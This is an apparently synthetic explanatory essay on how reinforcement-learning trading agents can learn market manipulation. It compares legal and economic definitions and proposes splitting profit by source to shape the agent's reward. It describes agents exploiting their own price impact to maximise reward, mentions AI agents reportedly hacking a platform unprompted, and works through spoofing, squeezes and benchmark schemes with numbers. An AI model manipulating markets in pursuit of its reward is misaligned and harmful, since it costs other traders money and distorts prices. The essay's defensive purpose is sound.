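# Separating manipulative profit from legitimate profit in trading agents that learn

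## Markets, manipulation and trading agents that learn

Market manipulation means distorting an asset's price, or other traders' picture of its supply and demand, in order to profit from the distortion. Some manipulators lie, for instance by spreading a false rumour about a company. Others use spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel so that other traders misread supply or demand. In the hardest cases, a trader openly buys and sells real shares, without lying or cancelling orders, and makes money only because those trades moved the price.

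The United States banned manipulation in 1934, after Congress came to see it as a principal cause of the 1929 crash, and lawyers have argued ever since about what the ban covers. In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) found that federal courts were split over whether trading alone can ever count as manipulation. They tallied 229 enforcement actions for manipulation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in five years, nearly as many as the 237 for insider trading.

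Software now does much of the trading, and while older programs followed rules written by a programmer, some newer ones learn a strategy by trial and error. A program that learns this way can end up manipulating a market even though nobody told it to. One way to address this is to identify the sources of its profit and reward it only for the legitimate ones. Whether this can work depends first on how trades move prices.

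### The order book and the people who use it

Most shares trade on electronic limit order books. A limit order is a commitment to buy or sell up to a stated number of shares at a stated price, binding until its owner cancels it. The bid is the highest price at which anyone has committed to buy, and the offer is the lowest price at which anyone has committed to sell. The spread is the difference between the two, and the mid price is their average. With a bid of $10.00 and an offer of $10.10, the spread is ten cents and the mid price is $10.05.

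Someone who wants to trade at once sends a market order, which the exchange's computer matches with the best limit order on the other side. A buyer pays $10.10 and a seller receives $10.00, so each gives up five cents against the mid price. A large order uses up the shares available at the best price, and the rest of it trades at worse prices.

Three kinds of participant trade through this order book. An informed trader knows more about the asset's value than the price reflects. That knowledge may come from careful analysis of public facts or from a tip that insider-trading law forbids using. An uninformed trader lacks such knowledge and trades to save, raise cash, adjust a portfolio's risk, or have fun. A liquidity supplier stands ready to buy and sell at posted prices. Today this is typically a high-frequency trading firm, which sets its prices by watching orders and other firms' quotes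 rather than by studying the companies whose shares it trades.

The supplier makes money by buying at the bid and selling at the higher offer, but it cannot see who is on the other side of a trade. An informed trader buys only when the share is worth more than the offer and sells only when it is worth less than the bid, so the supplier loses on average when it deals with one. Economists call this adverse selection. Fox and colleagues explain that the supplier survives by setting a spread wide enough that its gains from uninformed traders cover these losses.

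A simplified version of a model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985 shows why prices rise after purchases. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $9.80 or $10.30, and one order in five comes from an informed trader who knows which. The other four come from uninformed traders who are as likely to buy as to sell. If the share is worth $10.30, the chance that the next order is a purchase is 60% (20% from the informed trader plus half of the remaining 80%). If it is worth $9.80, the chance is 40%. So when a purchase arrives, the supplier should raise the probability it assigns to the higher value from 50% to 60%, and its estimate of the share's value from $10.05 to 0.6 × $10.30 + 0.4 × $9.80 = $10.10.

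The lowest offer the supplier can post without losing money on average is $10.10. At that price it earns five cents from each uninformed buyer and loses twenty cents to each informed one. There are four uninformed buyers for every informed one, so the gains and losses cancel. The same reasoning gives a bid of $10.00.

Now let several purchases arrive in a row. After each one the supplier repeats the calculation, starting from its new odds.

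| Purchases so far | Supplier's odds on $10.30 | Bid | Offer | Mid price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $10.000 | $10.100 | $10.050 |
| 1 | 60% | $10.050 | $10.146 | $10.098 |
| 2 | 69% | $10.100 | $10.186 | $10.143 |
| 3 | 77% | $10.146 | $10.218 | $10.182 |

If an informed trader is making the purchases, the market is working as it should, because the price moves towards the share's value. This improves price accuracy, which is how close the market price is to that value. But the supplier raises its quotes by the same amount when the buyer knows nothing, because the buyer might be informed and the supplier can't check.

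A trader's price impact is the change in price that the trader's own orders cause. The impact is permanent if it lasts and temporary if it affects only the trade that caused it.

### When moving the price pays

Being able to push a price up is not enough to make a profit, because the manipulator then has to sell. In the example above, a trader with no information buys three shares for $10.100, $10.146 and $10.186, then sells them for $10.146, $10.100 and $10.050. This round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding, loses about 14 cents. Each sale undoes the effect of one purchase on the price, and the trader loses money to the spread.

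The strategy pays when purchases move the price more than sales do. Fox and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary trader, Mani, who has no information about the company but has good reason to expect a lopsided response. The quotes start at $10.00 and $10.10. Mani buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days, and each day's excess of purchases leads suppliers to raise both quotes by ten cents. He pays $10.10 on the first day and $11.00 on the last, $10.55 on average. Then he sells 1,000 shares a day for ten days, and each day's selling lowers the quotes by only five cents. He receives $11.00 on the first day and $10.55 on the last, an average of $10.775. His profit is 10,000 × $0.225 = $2,250. (The article prints an average sale price of $10.75 and a profit of $2,000, but its own steps lead to the slightly higher figures.)

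If his sales had moved the quotes by the full ten cents, he would have broken even. If his orders had not moved the quotes at all, he would have bought at $10.10, sold at $10.00 and lost $1,000.

Mani profits at the expense of liquidity suppliers. Once they expect to meet traders like him, they widen their spreads to compensate, and everyone else pays more to trade. The opportunity might arise when few shares are on offer near the best price and many buyers are about to arrive, so that a quick trader can push the price up and sell to the newcomers. Fox and colleagues think such conditions are real but relatively infrequent. A program that trades all day and constantly searches for profitable trades is well placed to find them, which is a reason to take them seriously even though they are rare.

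### What a learning agent maximises

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a program by trial and error against a numerical score. At each step the program, or agent, receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action, and receives a number (the reward). The rule that turns states into actions is its policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that total reward goes up. For the trading agent that Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied, the state consists of the shares it holds, the time step and the market price, and the action is the number of shares to buy or sell. The obvious reward for such an agent is cash profit. Write v for the number of shares it buys at a given step (negative if it sells) and p for the price per share at which it trades. Over a round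 trip of T steps its profit is then

X = −(v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + v_T p_T)

which is money received for sales minus money paid for purchases.

Profit maximisation is a common objective for trading agents. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, train a liquidity-supplying agent to maximise trading revenue while controlling its holdings. Agents built on language models can receive the same goal in plain English. A prompt in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) gives the agent its profit formula (the quantity bought multiplied by the difference between the asset's value and the price) and instructs it to maximise total profit over all periods.

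The cash formula gives three different agents the same score of $2,250. The first trades exactly as Mani did. The second has worked out from public filings that the company's results will be good. It makes the same purchases as Mani on the same ten days at the same prices, then sells its 10,000 shares after the announcement at an average of $10.775. The third supplies liquidity in a quiet market, buying 22,500 shares at $10.00 and selling them at $10.10.

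The training algorithm receives the same number each time, so it does not favor one policy over another. The formula uses only prices at which the agent traded. Telling Mani from the analyst requires the undisturbed price, which is the mid price that would have prevailed if the agent had placed no orders. In Mani's market that price was about $10.05 throughout, while in the analyst's market it would have jumped on the announcement even if the analyst had bought no shares.

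Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a speech at Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), that whatever measure goes into the reward function becomes the target. In markets, he said, the individual trader's measure is return, while the common good is a stable and efficient market. Human traders also chase returns, but they have usually heard of market-abuse law, whereas an agent has encountered only what it was trained on. Tsaknaki and colleagues warn that such an agent may learn to exploit its own price impact by following its reward, and in their simulations a learning agent found profitable round trips of this kind.

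### What the law forbids

Two provisions of the US Securities Exchange Act matter most here. Section 9(a)(2) prohibits a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". Section 10(b) forbids "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks the SEC's rules.

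Neither section 9(a)(2) nor section 10(b) gives a trader much guidance. Buying shares always creates actual trading and often moves the price, so, as Fox and colleagues point out, the first half of section 9(a)(2) describes almost any strategy, and only the clause about purpose can distinguish manipulation from other trading. Section 10(b) does not define "manipulative", and the SEC's one attempt to define it by rule refers back to section 9.

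In European Union law, Article 12(1)(a) of the Market Abuse Regulation (consolidated text of 2024) defines manipulation by its effects and does not mention intent. It covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". Article 12(2)(c) explicitly mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, and its examples include entering orders to start or worsen a trend. Article 12(1)(a) does not apply if the trader establishes both that the reasons for the behaviour were legitimate and that it conforms with a market practice a regulator has formally accepted under Article 13.

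### Whose purpose?

Intent is hard to prove even against a person. Mani's order record looks much like that of an investor who bought an underpriced share and sold it after the price rose. Prosecutors use emails and recordings to prove intent. In one case that Fox and colleagues describe, the SEC had tapes of two brothers calling on their agents to "clobber" a company's stock.

A learned policy leaves no such tapes. It consists of numerical weights that training has adjusted towards higher reward. Fox and colleagues would not treat someone as a manipulator for unknowingly profiting from a lopsided price response, which seems right for a person who does it once. In training, though, the first manipulative profit is this kind of accident. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards whatever earned the reward, and after enough repetitions the policy does it routinely, even if nobody involved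 ever believed anything about price responses.

The law can still reach some firms. If an engineer sees in the test results that the agent makes its money by pushing prices, and deploys it anyway, a court can examine the engineer's state of mind in the ordinary way. The gap concerns firms that never checked how the agent makes its money. "Ought to have known" would be a natural standard for them, but Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation applies those words to spreading false information and supplying false inputs to benchmarks, not to trading. The effects test in Article 12(1)(a) avoids the question of state of mind at first, but the question returns when a firm relies on the defence of legitimate reasons. A learned policy places its orders because similar orders scored well in training, and a regulator seems unlikely to accept that as a legitimate reason.

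After OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without human instruction, the securities lawyer Joseph A. Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could stand in for scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, if no person is behind a financial crime. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, scheduled a forum for 28 October 2026 on autonomous trading agents and the oversight their transactions might need, according to *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (EconoTimes, 2026).

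It may be possible to identify manipulation without direct evidence of what the trader intended. Fox and colleagues identify an improper purpose by elimination. They consider the other reasons a person might have for trading, such as information, supplying liquidity or adjusting risk. If none of these explains a trade that the trader expected to be profitable, the expected profit must come from the price movement alone. Other economists, including Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan, would judge a strategy by its effect on price accuracy and liquidity. But elimination is attractive to anyone training an agent because it turns a question about motive into one about accounting, which a developer can do while the agent is still learning. Can the developer split the agent's profit by source during training, and if so, what reward should replace X?

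## Choosing a definition of illegal manipulation

To remove manipulative profit from an agent's reward, a developer first has to decide which profit is manipulative. US regulators give little help. When a trader has told no lies and cancelled no orders, the SEC and the CFTC treat an ordinary purchase as manipulative if the trader made it with manipulative intent. The legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher objected in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) that this theory leaves out how such trades harm the market. It also gives a developer nothing to measure.

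Economists and legal scholars have proposed more substantive definitions. Some define manipulation by what a strategy does to the market, others by where the trader's money comes from. These definitions agree about many cases, but their disagreements matter for training because an agent is free to earn money in any way the chosen definition doesn't cover.

### Definitions by effect on the market

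Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, call trading illegal price manipulation only if the trader intends to pursue a scheme that does two kinds of economic harm. The scheme must make prices less accurate, so that they become a worse guide to where resources should go, and it must also leave markets "less liquid for risk transfer". Under this definition, a scheme that does only one of these is not illegal price manipulation, however profitable it is.

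Price accuracy matters because companies raise money at the market price and owners judge managers by it, so a wrong price can send capital to the wrong projects. Liquidity is how cheaply and quickly people can trade. When it falls, investors have to pay more to pass on a risk and may decide to keep it.

Mani's scheme does both kinds of harm. It makes the price less accurate by leaving the mid price at $10.55 when it would otherwise have been about $10.05. The loss of liquidity takes longer to appear. Suppliers lose $2,250 to him, and if they expect a scheme like his every month, they have to earn that money back from everyone else. If other traders buy and sell 225,000 shares a month, suppliers need an extra cent on each share, so they widen the spread from ten cents to twelve.

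Which harm is worse depends on how quickly the price recovers. Fox and colleagues argue that if it recovers quickly, for instance because the company announces that it has no news, the inaccuracy is trivial and the wider spread is the main damage. If the price stays wrong until later earnings reports, the inaccuracy may matter more.

The analyst who bought the same shares at the same prices also costs the suppliers $2,250 and gives them a reason to widen the spread. But the analyst's purchases make the price more accurate by moving it towards what the company's results justify, so they are not manipulation under the two-part test. The test does not depend on the trader's profit, so a scheme that damages both accuracy and liquidity would be manipulation even if it lost money.

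Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, defines manipulation by its effect on price, as "intentional conduct that causes market prices to diverge from their competitive level", or that makes an existing divergence worse. He stresses that the conduct must distort the price and not just move it, since informed trading also moves prices and normally improves them. Distorting a price means pushing it away from where competition among traders would have put it.

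This definition comes from commodity markets, where the classic manipulation is the squeeze. A futures contract is an agreement to deliver a commodity at a set place and date for a price agreed in advance. A seller can deliver or get out of the obligation by buying the contract back, and will choose whichever is cheaper. A trader can exploit that choice by buying contracts for more of the commodity than is in stock at the delivery point.

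Suppose a trader holds contracts for 300 tonnes of grain at $200 a tonne, and the warehouses at the delivery point hold only 100 tonnes. The trader demands delivery of 200 tonnes. Sellers have to bring in another 100 tonnes from increasingly distant places, and the last of it costs them $220 a tonne. A seller facing that cost will pay up to $220 a tonne to buy back a contract instead, so the trader sells the contracts for the other 100 tonnes at $220 a tonne and makes $2,000 on them.

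The trader now owns 200 tonnes of grain, bought at $200 a tonne, in a place that has far too much of it. If the trader sells it at $194 a tonne, they lose $1,200 on the grain but still make $800 overall. At $190, they would break even. Traders call selling off the commodity "burying the corpse", and Pirrong notes that some attempts have been ruinous because traders misjudged how much of the commodity would arrive.

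The distortion in this example is $20, the amount by which the contract price exceeded the competitive price. Nobody observes the competitive price directly. For squeezes, Pirrong recommends comparing the suspect contract's price with the prices of contracts for later delivery and with prices in other places, because a squeeze raises the price of the expiring contract relative to both.

The word "intentional" in his definition also causes some trouble. Pirrong mentions a dispute over warehouse owners who allegedly slowed the release of aluminium to earn more from storing it. They argued that even if this had affected the futures price, they had not manipulated it, because affecting it was never their purpose. A firm could make a similar argument about the side effects of an agent it trained to make money.

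### Definitions by the source of profit

In 1991 Daniel Fischel and David Ross worked out what a profit-based definition of manipulation would require, then argued against adopting one. Under this definition, a manipulative trader intends to move the price in a certain direction, does not believe it would have gone that way otherwise, and profits solely from moving it rather than from valuable information. They thought nobody could apply the definition in practice and concluded that "the concept of manipulation should be abandoned".

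They argued in part that manipulation by trading is unprofitable. In a liquid market, they said, shareholders will sell to a willing buyer and switch to similar shares, so purchases don't affect the price. And if traders do suspect that a buyer knows something, they will suspect the same when that buyer sells. The price then falls back, and the manipulator has lost the spread. This is why the three-share round trip lost about 14 cents.

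Fox and colleagues answer that suppliers in an anonymous market have to treat every order as possibly informed, so prices do move. They add that suppliers sometimes respond unequally to purchases and sales, in ways a trader can predict. For example, suppliers react more strongly to orders just before an earnings announcement, when someone may be trading on a leak, than just after it. A manipulator can therefore buy before the announcement and sell afterwards. This is risky because if real insiders are selling at the same time, the manipulator may be left with a huge holding when the bad news arrives.

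Manipulators can also exploit stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price passes a certain level. For instance, a trader who has bet on a falling price may leave an order to buy if the price rises too far, to limit the loss. A manipulator who pushes the price up to that level triggers these purchases, which push it higher still.

Fischel and Ross also argued that no observable conduct separates manipulative trades from useful ones, so a ban would deter honest traders. Fox and colleagues partly concede this. In the earnings case, they think only direct evidence, such as an email, can distinguish the manipulator from an investor who did good research. But a trader looking for stop-loss orders, or for an order book with few shares on offer, has to place small test orders, which show up in trading records. Where no document reveals the trader's purpose, they would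 punish a profitable round trip like Mani's only if the trader had placed such test orders first.

Their own test by elimination is close to the definition that Fischel and Ross thought unworkable. Any expected profit counts as manipulative if nothing on a list of legitimate reasons for trading explains it. The list includes using information, supplying liquidity, adjusting risk, earning an ordinary return on savings and raising cash. It also includes buying or selling when the price reaches a level the trader chose after studying public information, and watching the order flow for signs of informed traders in order to trade alongside them.

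The test applies to any part of a person's trading. If the analyst's information justifies buying 10,000 shares, and the analyst buys another 2,000 just to raise the price before selling, only the extra 2,000 are manipulative. The test concerns expected profit, so a lucky accident does not count. A person's expectations are hard to establish, but a developer can run a trained agent through thousands of simulated trading days and compute its average profit.

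The weak point is the list of legitimate reasons, which Fox and colleagues do not present as complete. If it omits a legitimate reason, trades made for that reason are counted as manipulative. Trades that follow the order flow are also hard to classify. An agent that buys because others are buying may have detected an informed trader, or it may be reacting to purchases that its own earlier orders set off.

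Fox and colleagues distinguish three types of manipulation by how the trader makes money. They call Mani's type naked open-market manipulation, because the profit comes entirely from his own round trip. In open-market manipulation with an external interest, the trader gains from something else that depends on the price, such as an executive's bonus. In misstatement manipulation, the trader spreads a false story, trades at the distorted price and waits for the truth to come out.

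Some schemes are hard to classify. Fox and colleagues describe a $250,000 bond that its holder can convert into shares at that day's market price. The shares trade at $10. The holder borrows 50,000 shares and sells them, driving the price down to $5 and receiving an average of $7.50 each, or $375,000. At $5 the bond converts into exactly 50,000 shares, which the holder uses to repay the loan, so the holder has turned a $250,000 bond into $375,000.

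The bond looks like an external interest, but Fox and colleagues find it easier to treat the scheme as a naked manipulation in which the second half of the round trip has no price impact. Either way, the trader's stock exchange records would show 50,000 shares sold and none bought. The source of the profit is visible only if the accounts also include the bond.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter, in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, start from trades that lose money. People normally bid no more than they think an asset is worth, so others take a high bid as evidence of a high value. Someone willing to lose money can exploit this assumption without controlling much of the market. Ledgerwood and Carpenter define loss-based manipulation as "intentionally losing money on anomalous price-making trades" to benefit related positions whose value depends on the resulting price. They call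 the losing trades the trigger, the positions that gain the target, and the price that connects them the nexus.

Suppose a trader has a private contract that pays 100,000 times a share's closing mid price. The contract is an external holding, a position outside the market whose value depends on a price inside it. The bid is $10.00 and the ask is $10.10. Just before the close, the trader buys 3,000 shares in three equal lots at $10.10, $10.20 and $10.30. Each lot raises both quotes by ten cents, so the closing mid price is $10.35 instead of $10.05. The quotes fall back overnight because there was no news, and the trader sells the shares gradually at $10.00. The trader loses $600 on the shares and gains $30,000 on the contract.

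Ledgerwood and Carpenter measure losses against the best alternative the trader passed up, so a trade can count as a loss even if it makes an accounting profit. They accept that people lose money for innocent reasons, including stupidity and an urgent need for cash, so they look for losses that recur or that stand out from the trader's usual behaviour.

Hedgers, like manipulators, accept losses in one place against gains in another. Financier Worldwide's *How to think about market manipulation* describes telling them apart by comparing the gain on the target with the loss on the trigger, since manipulation pays only if the gain is larger. A trader who lost $1 million on trades that moved an index and recovered $800,000 on other positions would be $200,000 behind, which is decent evidence of innocence if the trader is human. It is much weaker evidence for an agent in training, which may be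 most of the way to learning a scheme that will soon make money.

The CFTC did not adopt the loss-based definition in its own rule. An official explained that the definition was narrower than the authority Congress had given the agency, and Brattle's *Triggers and Targets* (2017) concedes this. Ledgerwood and Carpenter therefore also count false statements and market power as triggers. A manipulator loses no money by lying, and market power is profitable in itself, so a search for losing trades would miss both.

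In 1992, Robert Jarrow proposed a stricter definition, under which only strategies that never lose money and sometimes make it count as manipulation. Pirrong thinks this is too limiting, because many strategies that distort prices are risky. The grain squeeze, for example, makes $800 if the leftover grain sells at $194 and loses money if the grain sells below $190.

### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six strategies. Fischel and Ross share a column with Fox and colleagues because they disagreed mainly about whether anyone could use the definition. Where a source does not discuss a strategy, the entry follows from the wording of the source's definition.

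| Strategy | Prices less accurate and markets less liquid (Kyle and Viswanathan) | Price pushed away from competitive level (Pirrong) | Profit from price movement alone (Fischel and Ross; Fox and colleagues) | Deliberate loss to benefit a linked position (Ledgerwood and Carpenter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying after good research | No, accuracy improves | No | No, information explains it | No, the purchase should pay by itself |
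| Routine market making | No, liquidity improves | No | No, supplying liquidity explains it | No |
| Pump and dump without false statements (Mani) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on how one measures the loss |
| Spoofing | Yes, if suppliers widen their spreads | Yes | Yes | Only if fraud counts as a trigger |
| Squeeze | Yes, if it drives hedgers away | Yes | Probably | Yes, though the loss comes after the gain |
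| Trading at a loss to move a benchmark | Doubtful, liquidity may not fall | Yes | Yes, counting the external holding | Yes |

Mani is a difficult case for the loss-based definition because he has no separate target, so the shares he bought early on have to serve as the target. On the tenth day he buys 1,000 shares at $11.00, and he can sell them at the same price the next day, so this lot breaks even in cash. But buying it raises the average price of his other 9,000 shares from $10.70 to $10.75, which is worth $450 to him. Measured against the undisturbed price of $10.05, the tenth lot loses 95 cents a share, and the scheme fits the definition well.

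Spoofing causes a different problem because it need not involve an uneconomic trade. Suppose an agent that wants to buy 1,000 shares first posts large sell orders that it plans to cancel. Suppliers expect the price to fall and lower their offer from $10.10 to $10.05. The agent buys at $10.05, saving $50, and cancels the sell orders. Those orders never traded, so they made no loss. Someone looking only for uneconomic trades would see a purchase at a good price and miss the spoofing.

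Fox and colleagues do not include squeezes among their three types of manipulation, but they say the types may not be exhaustive. None of the legitimate reasons they list explains why a trader would insist on taking 200 tonnes of grain and then dump it at a loss. Ledgerwood and Carpenter discuss a copper trader who cornered the market with less than five per cent of the physical supply. They attribute the corner to his willingness to trade uneconomically at the one delivery point that set the price, not to market power in the usual sense.

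The sharpest disagreement is over benchmarks, which are published prices that contracts refer to, such as a closing price. In the example with the private contract, liquidity suppliers made $600 by selling 3,000 shares at an average of $10.20 and buying them back at $10.00. Fox and colleagues point out that suppliers who expect no losses from this kind of trader have no reason to widen their spreads, so liquidity does not suffer. The only harm was to accuracy, because the closing price was wrong by 30 cents for one night. Under the two-part test, the trader would escape liability and keep a profit of $29,400.

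One could reply that "less liquid for risk transfer" ought to cover the contracts as well as the shares. People who hedge with such contracts will hedge less if they stop trusting the closing price. Fox and colleagues describe a similar harm, which is that parties who cannot rely on a market price have to write more complicated contracts or monitor one another's trading, and both cost money.

Like an official closing price, the best price on any exchange can serve as a benchmark. The firms that fill retail investors' orders promise a slightly better price than that, so anyone who moves the exchange price also changes what these firms pay. In *Manipulating Citadel*, Fox, Glosten and Guan (2024) consider the legal status of strategies that profit at these firms' expense uncertain, and expect them to spread widely if courts allow them.

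### Should one harm be enough?

Fox and colleagues object more generally that, under the two-part test, a strategy that improves accuracy or liquidity a little would not count as manipulation even if it damaged the other a great deal.

Propping up a price, for example, makes the market very liquid for sellers but keeps the price too high. A broker that has sold a new share issue to its customers might offer to buy every share anyone wants to sell, at far more than the shares are worth. In one case that Fox and colleagues describe, a broker did this for seven months, until it had to close, and the share price fell by 75% in a day. Insider trading does the opposite, making prices more accurate and markets less liquid, and Fox and colleagues judge it harmful on balance.

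Requiring both harms still has some merit. If either were enough, the analyst would be a manipulator, because every informed purchase costs liquidity suppliers money. Weighing the gain in accuracy against the loss in liquidity, as the objection implies, is difficult because the two have no obvious common unit. Fox and colleagues describe their own attempts to do this for informed trading as "just reasoned judgments". A court would have to make such a judgment in every case, and a trader could not predict it. Insider trading, meanwhile, is already illegal under other rules.

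These arguments matter less when the definition is used in a reward function. A wrongful conviction can ruin someone, and the fear of one may deter useful research, whereas a developer who withholds reward too readily gets a less profitable agent. The benchmark scheme is also easy to learn if the agent has an external holding and is rewarded for its value, because it doesn't need a lopsided price response and the gain can be fifty times the loss. A definition that leaves out this scheme therefore seems hard to justify for training.

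### What a developer can compute

An agent's records typically contain its orders, the prices at which it traded, its holdings and the market quotes at each moment. The loss-based definition comes closest to being usable with these records alone. A program can add up what the agent lost on trades shortly before a closing price was set and compare that total with what its holdings gained from that price.

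This comparison works only if the records include external holdings. Ledgerwood and Carpenter warn that outsiders may be unable to see a trader's private contracts. The firm that owns the agent can look up its own contracts, but it has to remember to check them. The comparison is also only a screen. To show that the losing trades caused the price change, the developer needs an estimate of their price impact.

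It is easier to explain why an agent traded than why a person did. Ledgerwood and Carpenter admit that a human trader can almost always defend a loss by pointing to information that made the trade look sensible at the time. They quote Kyle and Viswanathan's remark that a legal scheme and an illegal one may involve identical behaviour, "differing only perhaps in private information in the mind of the perpetrator". But an agent gets its private information through its inputs, and the developer can store all of them.

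To apply the test that Fox and colleagues propose, the developer needs both records and a model of how the market responds to the agent's orders, because the test depends on what the price would have been without those orders. The model can be fairly simple. It has to cover how suppliers and other traders react to the agent, but it does not have to include the share's underlying value.

Pirrong's competitive price is harder to find than the undisturbed price, and the two can differ. If another trader is squeezing the grain market, the contract might trade at $220 even if the agent had never placed an order. The undisturbed price is then $220, but the competitive price is still $200. An agent that buys at $220 and pushes the price to $221 adds $1 to the existing $20 distortion. The developer can work that out only by modelling what the other traders are doing.

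The two-part test needs a model of the whole market. To measure accuracy, the developer has to know the share's underlying value, which nobody knows in a real market at the time of the trade. The harm to liquidity can't be measured from a single round trip, because the spread widens only once suppliers have learned to expect traders like Mani. It stayed at ten cents through all twenty days of his trading. To measure this harm, the developer would have to simulate suppliers that adapt to the agent over many runs, then compare their spreads with those in a market without the agent.

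The source of profit is the more practical basis for the reward, because the agent needs rewards while it is still learning, often after every trade. The developer can then test how the finished policy affects price accuracy and liquidity in a simulated market, where they know the underlying value because they chose it.

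## Splitting a trader's profit into three parts

To reward an agent based on where its profit comes from, a developer needs a rule for dividing the cash from each trade. The rule below only rearranges the price of each trade, so it holds for any trader in any market, whether or not the profit is legitimate. The hard part is finding the undisturbed price. A developer can get it in a simulator by rerunning the simulation without the agent, but has to estimate it in a real market.

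### The identity

Write x for the number of shares the agent buys at a step, negative if it sells. (The earlier formula for cash profit used v, which economists also use for value.) The price per share, p, is the sum of three amounts:

p = m₀ + I + s

Here m₀ is the undisturbed price at that moment. The displacement I is how far the agent's own orders have moved the mid price from m₀. The last term, s, is the gap between the trade price and the actual mid price.

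For example, suppose the undisturbed price m₀ is $10.05. The agent's earlier purchases have raised the mid price to $10.15, so I is ten cents. The agent now buys at the offer of $10.20, so s is five cents.

Cash profit on a round trip is −Σxp, where Σ means adding up over all the steps. Substituting for p gives

profit = −Σxm₀ − Σxs − ΣxI

The term −Σxm₀ is information profit, which is what the agent's trades would have earned at undisturbed prices. The term −Σxs is liquidity profit, and −ΣxI is own-impact profit. The three terms always add up to the cash profit.

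The identity applies to a completed round trip because an unsold holding has to be valued at some price, and the market price includes the agent's own displacement. *Stochastic portfolio theory with price impact* (2025) warns that valuing wealth at observed prices can inflate gains through the investor's own trading, and that strategies should be compared only after liquidation. By the end of the tenth day, Mani had paid $105,500 for his 10,000 shares. At the mid price of $11.05 they were worth $110,500, a paper profit of $5,000, which was more than twice what he finally made. If a training run has to stop while the agent still holds shares, the developer can avoid the inflated gain by valuing them at the undisturbed price.

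External holdings add one term to own-impact profit. If the agent holds a contract that pays h times the mid price at some fixing, such as the close, that term is h × I, with I measured at the fixing. The agent would have received the rest of the payment, h × m₀, even if it had not moved the price.

The trader with the private contract on 100,000 shares raised the closing mid price by 30 cents, which was worth $30,000. The trader bought the three lots of 1,000 shares at displacements of zero, ten and twenty cents, which cost an extra $300. Half the spread on the 6,000 shares bought and sold cost another $300. Information profit is therefore zero, liquidity profit is −$300 and own-impact profit is +$29,700, for a total of $29,400.

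The convertible bond that Fox and colleagues describe differs slightly because the number of shares it yields depends on the price. One can treat the conversion as a purchase of 50,000 shares at $5 when the undisturbed price is $10. The holder loses $125,000 by selling at an average of $2.50 below the undisturbed price, then gains $250,000 by converting at $5 below it. Own-impact profit is therefore $125,000, the scheme's entire profit.

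Researchers have used related splits for other purposes. *Ponzi Funds* (2024) divides an investment fund's returns into a self-inflated part, estimated from the price impact of money flowing into the fund, and a remainder that reflects news and exposure to risk.

### Four traders

An informed trader's own price impact normally costs them money. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard model of this. In its simplest version, an insider knows what an asset is worth, and noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set a single price equal to the asset's expected value given that total. On average the price is p₀ + λx, where p₀ is the price before trading, x is the insider's order and λ is the price rise per share.

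If the asset is worth v, the insider expects to make (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). For example, if the asset is worth $2 more than p₀ and λ is $0.001, the insider should buy 1,000 shares, which raises the price by $1 and leaves a profit of $1,000. Information profit is $2,000 and own-impact profit is −$1,000. Buying 1,500 shares would raise information profit to $3,000, but the impact would cost $2,250 and leave only $750.

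At the best order size, the insider always loses half of the information profit to price impact. Market makers set λ according to how much they stand to lose to insiders. It equals half the ratio of the standard deviation of the asset's value to the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders, so standard deviations of $2 and 1,000 shares would give the $0.001 used here.

An honest market maker might buy 1,000 shares a cent below the mid price and sell them a cent above it, while the mid price doesn't change. This earns $20, all of it liquidity profit.

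Real market makers also lose money to informed traders, and these losses appear as negative information profit. In the earlier example with quotes of $10.00 and $10.10, a supplier who sells at the offer earns five cents of liquidity profit and on average loses the same amount in information profit.

Now suppose the market maker is a spoofer. After buying 1,000 shares at a cent below the mid price, it posts large fake buy orders, which lead other traders to raise both quotes by four cents. It sells at a cent above the new mid price and cancels the fake orders. Liquidity profit is still $20, but own-impact profit is now $40. The split counts the effect of the fake orders because I includes displacement from all of the agent's orders, whether or not they trade. (If only the offer had moved, half of the $40 would have shown up as liquidity profit, which is one of several ambiguous cases.)

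Mani buys 1,000 shares at each displacement from $0.00 to $0.90 in ten-cent steps, which contributes −$4,500 to own-impact profit. He sells at displacements that start at $1.00 and fall by five cents a day to $0.55, which contributes +$7,750. He also pays five cents a share in half-spreads on 20,000 shares.

| Trader | Information profit | Liquidity profit | Own-impact profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
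| Kyle's insider | +$2,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Honest market maker | $0 | +$20 | $0 | +$20 |
| Spoofer | $0 | +$20 | +$40 | +$60 |
| Mani | $0 | −$1,000 | +$3,250 | +$2,250 |

The split also distinguishes Mani from the analyst and the liquidity supplier, who made the same $2,250. The supplier's profit is all liquidity profit. The analyst bought at the same prices as Mani, so the purchases again contribute −$4,500 to own-impact profit, and the half-spreads cost $1,000. Suppose the announcement removes any effect of those purchases on the price, and the analyst then sells at five cents below an average mid price of $10.825, without moving it. Information profit is 10,000 × ($10.825 − $10.05) = $7,750, and the total is $2,250. The analyst's own-impact profit is therefore −$4,500, compared with $3,250 for Mani, even though their purchases were identical.

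### Before or after the trade

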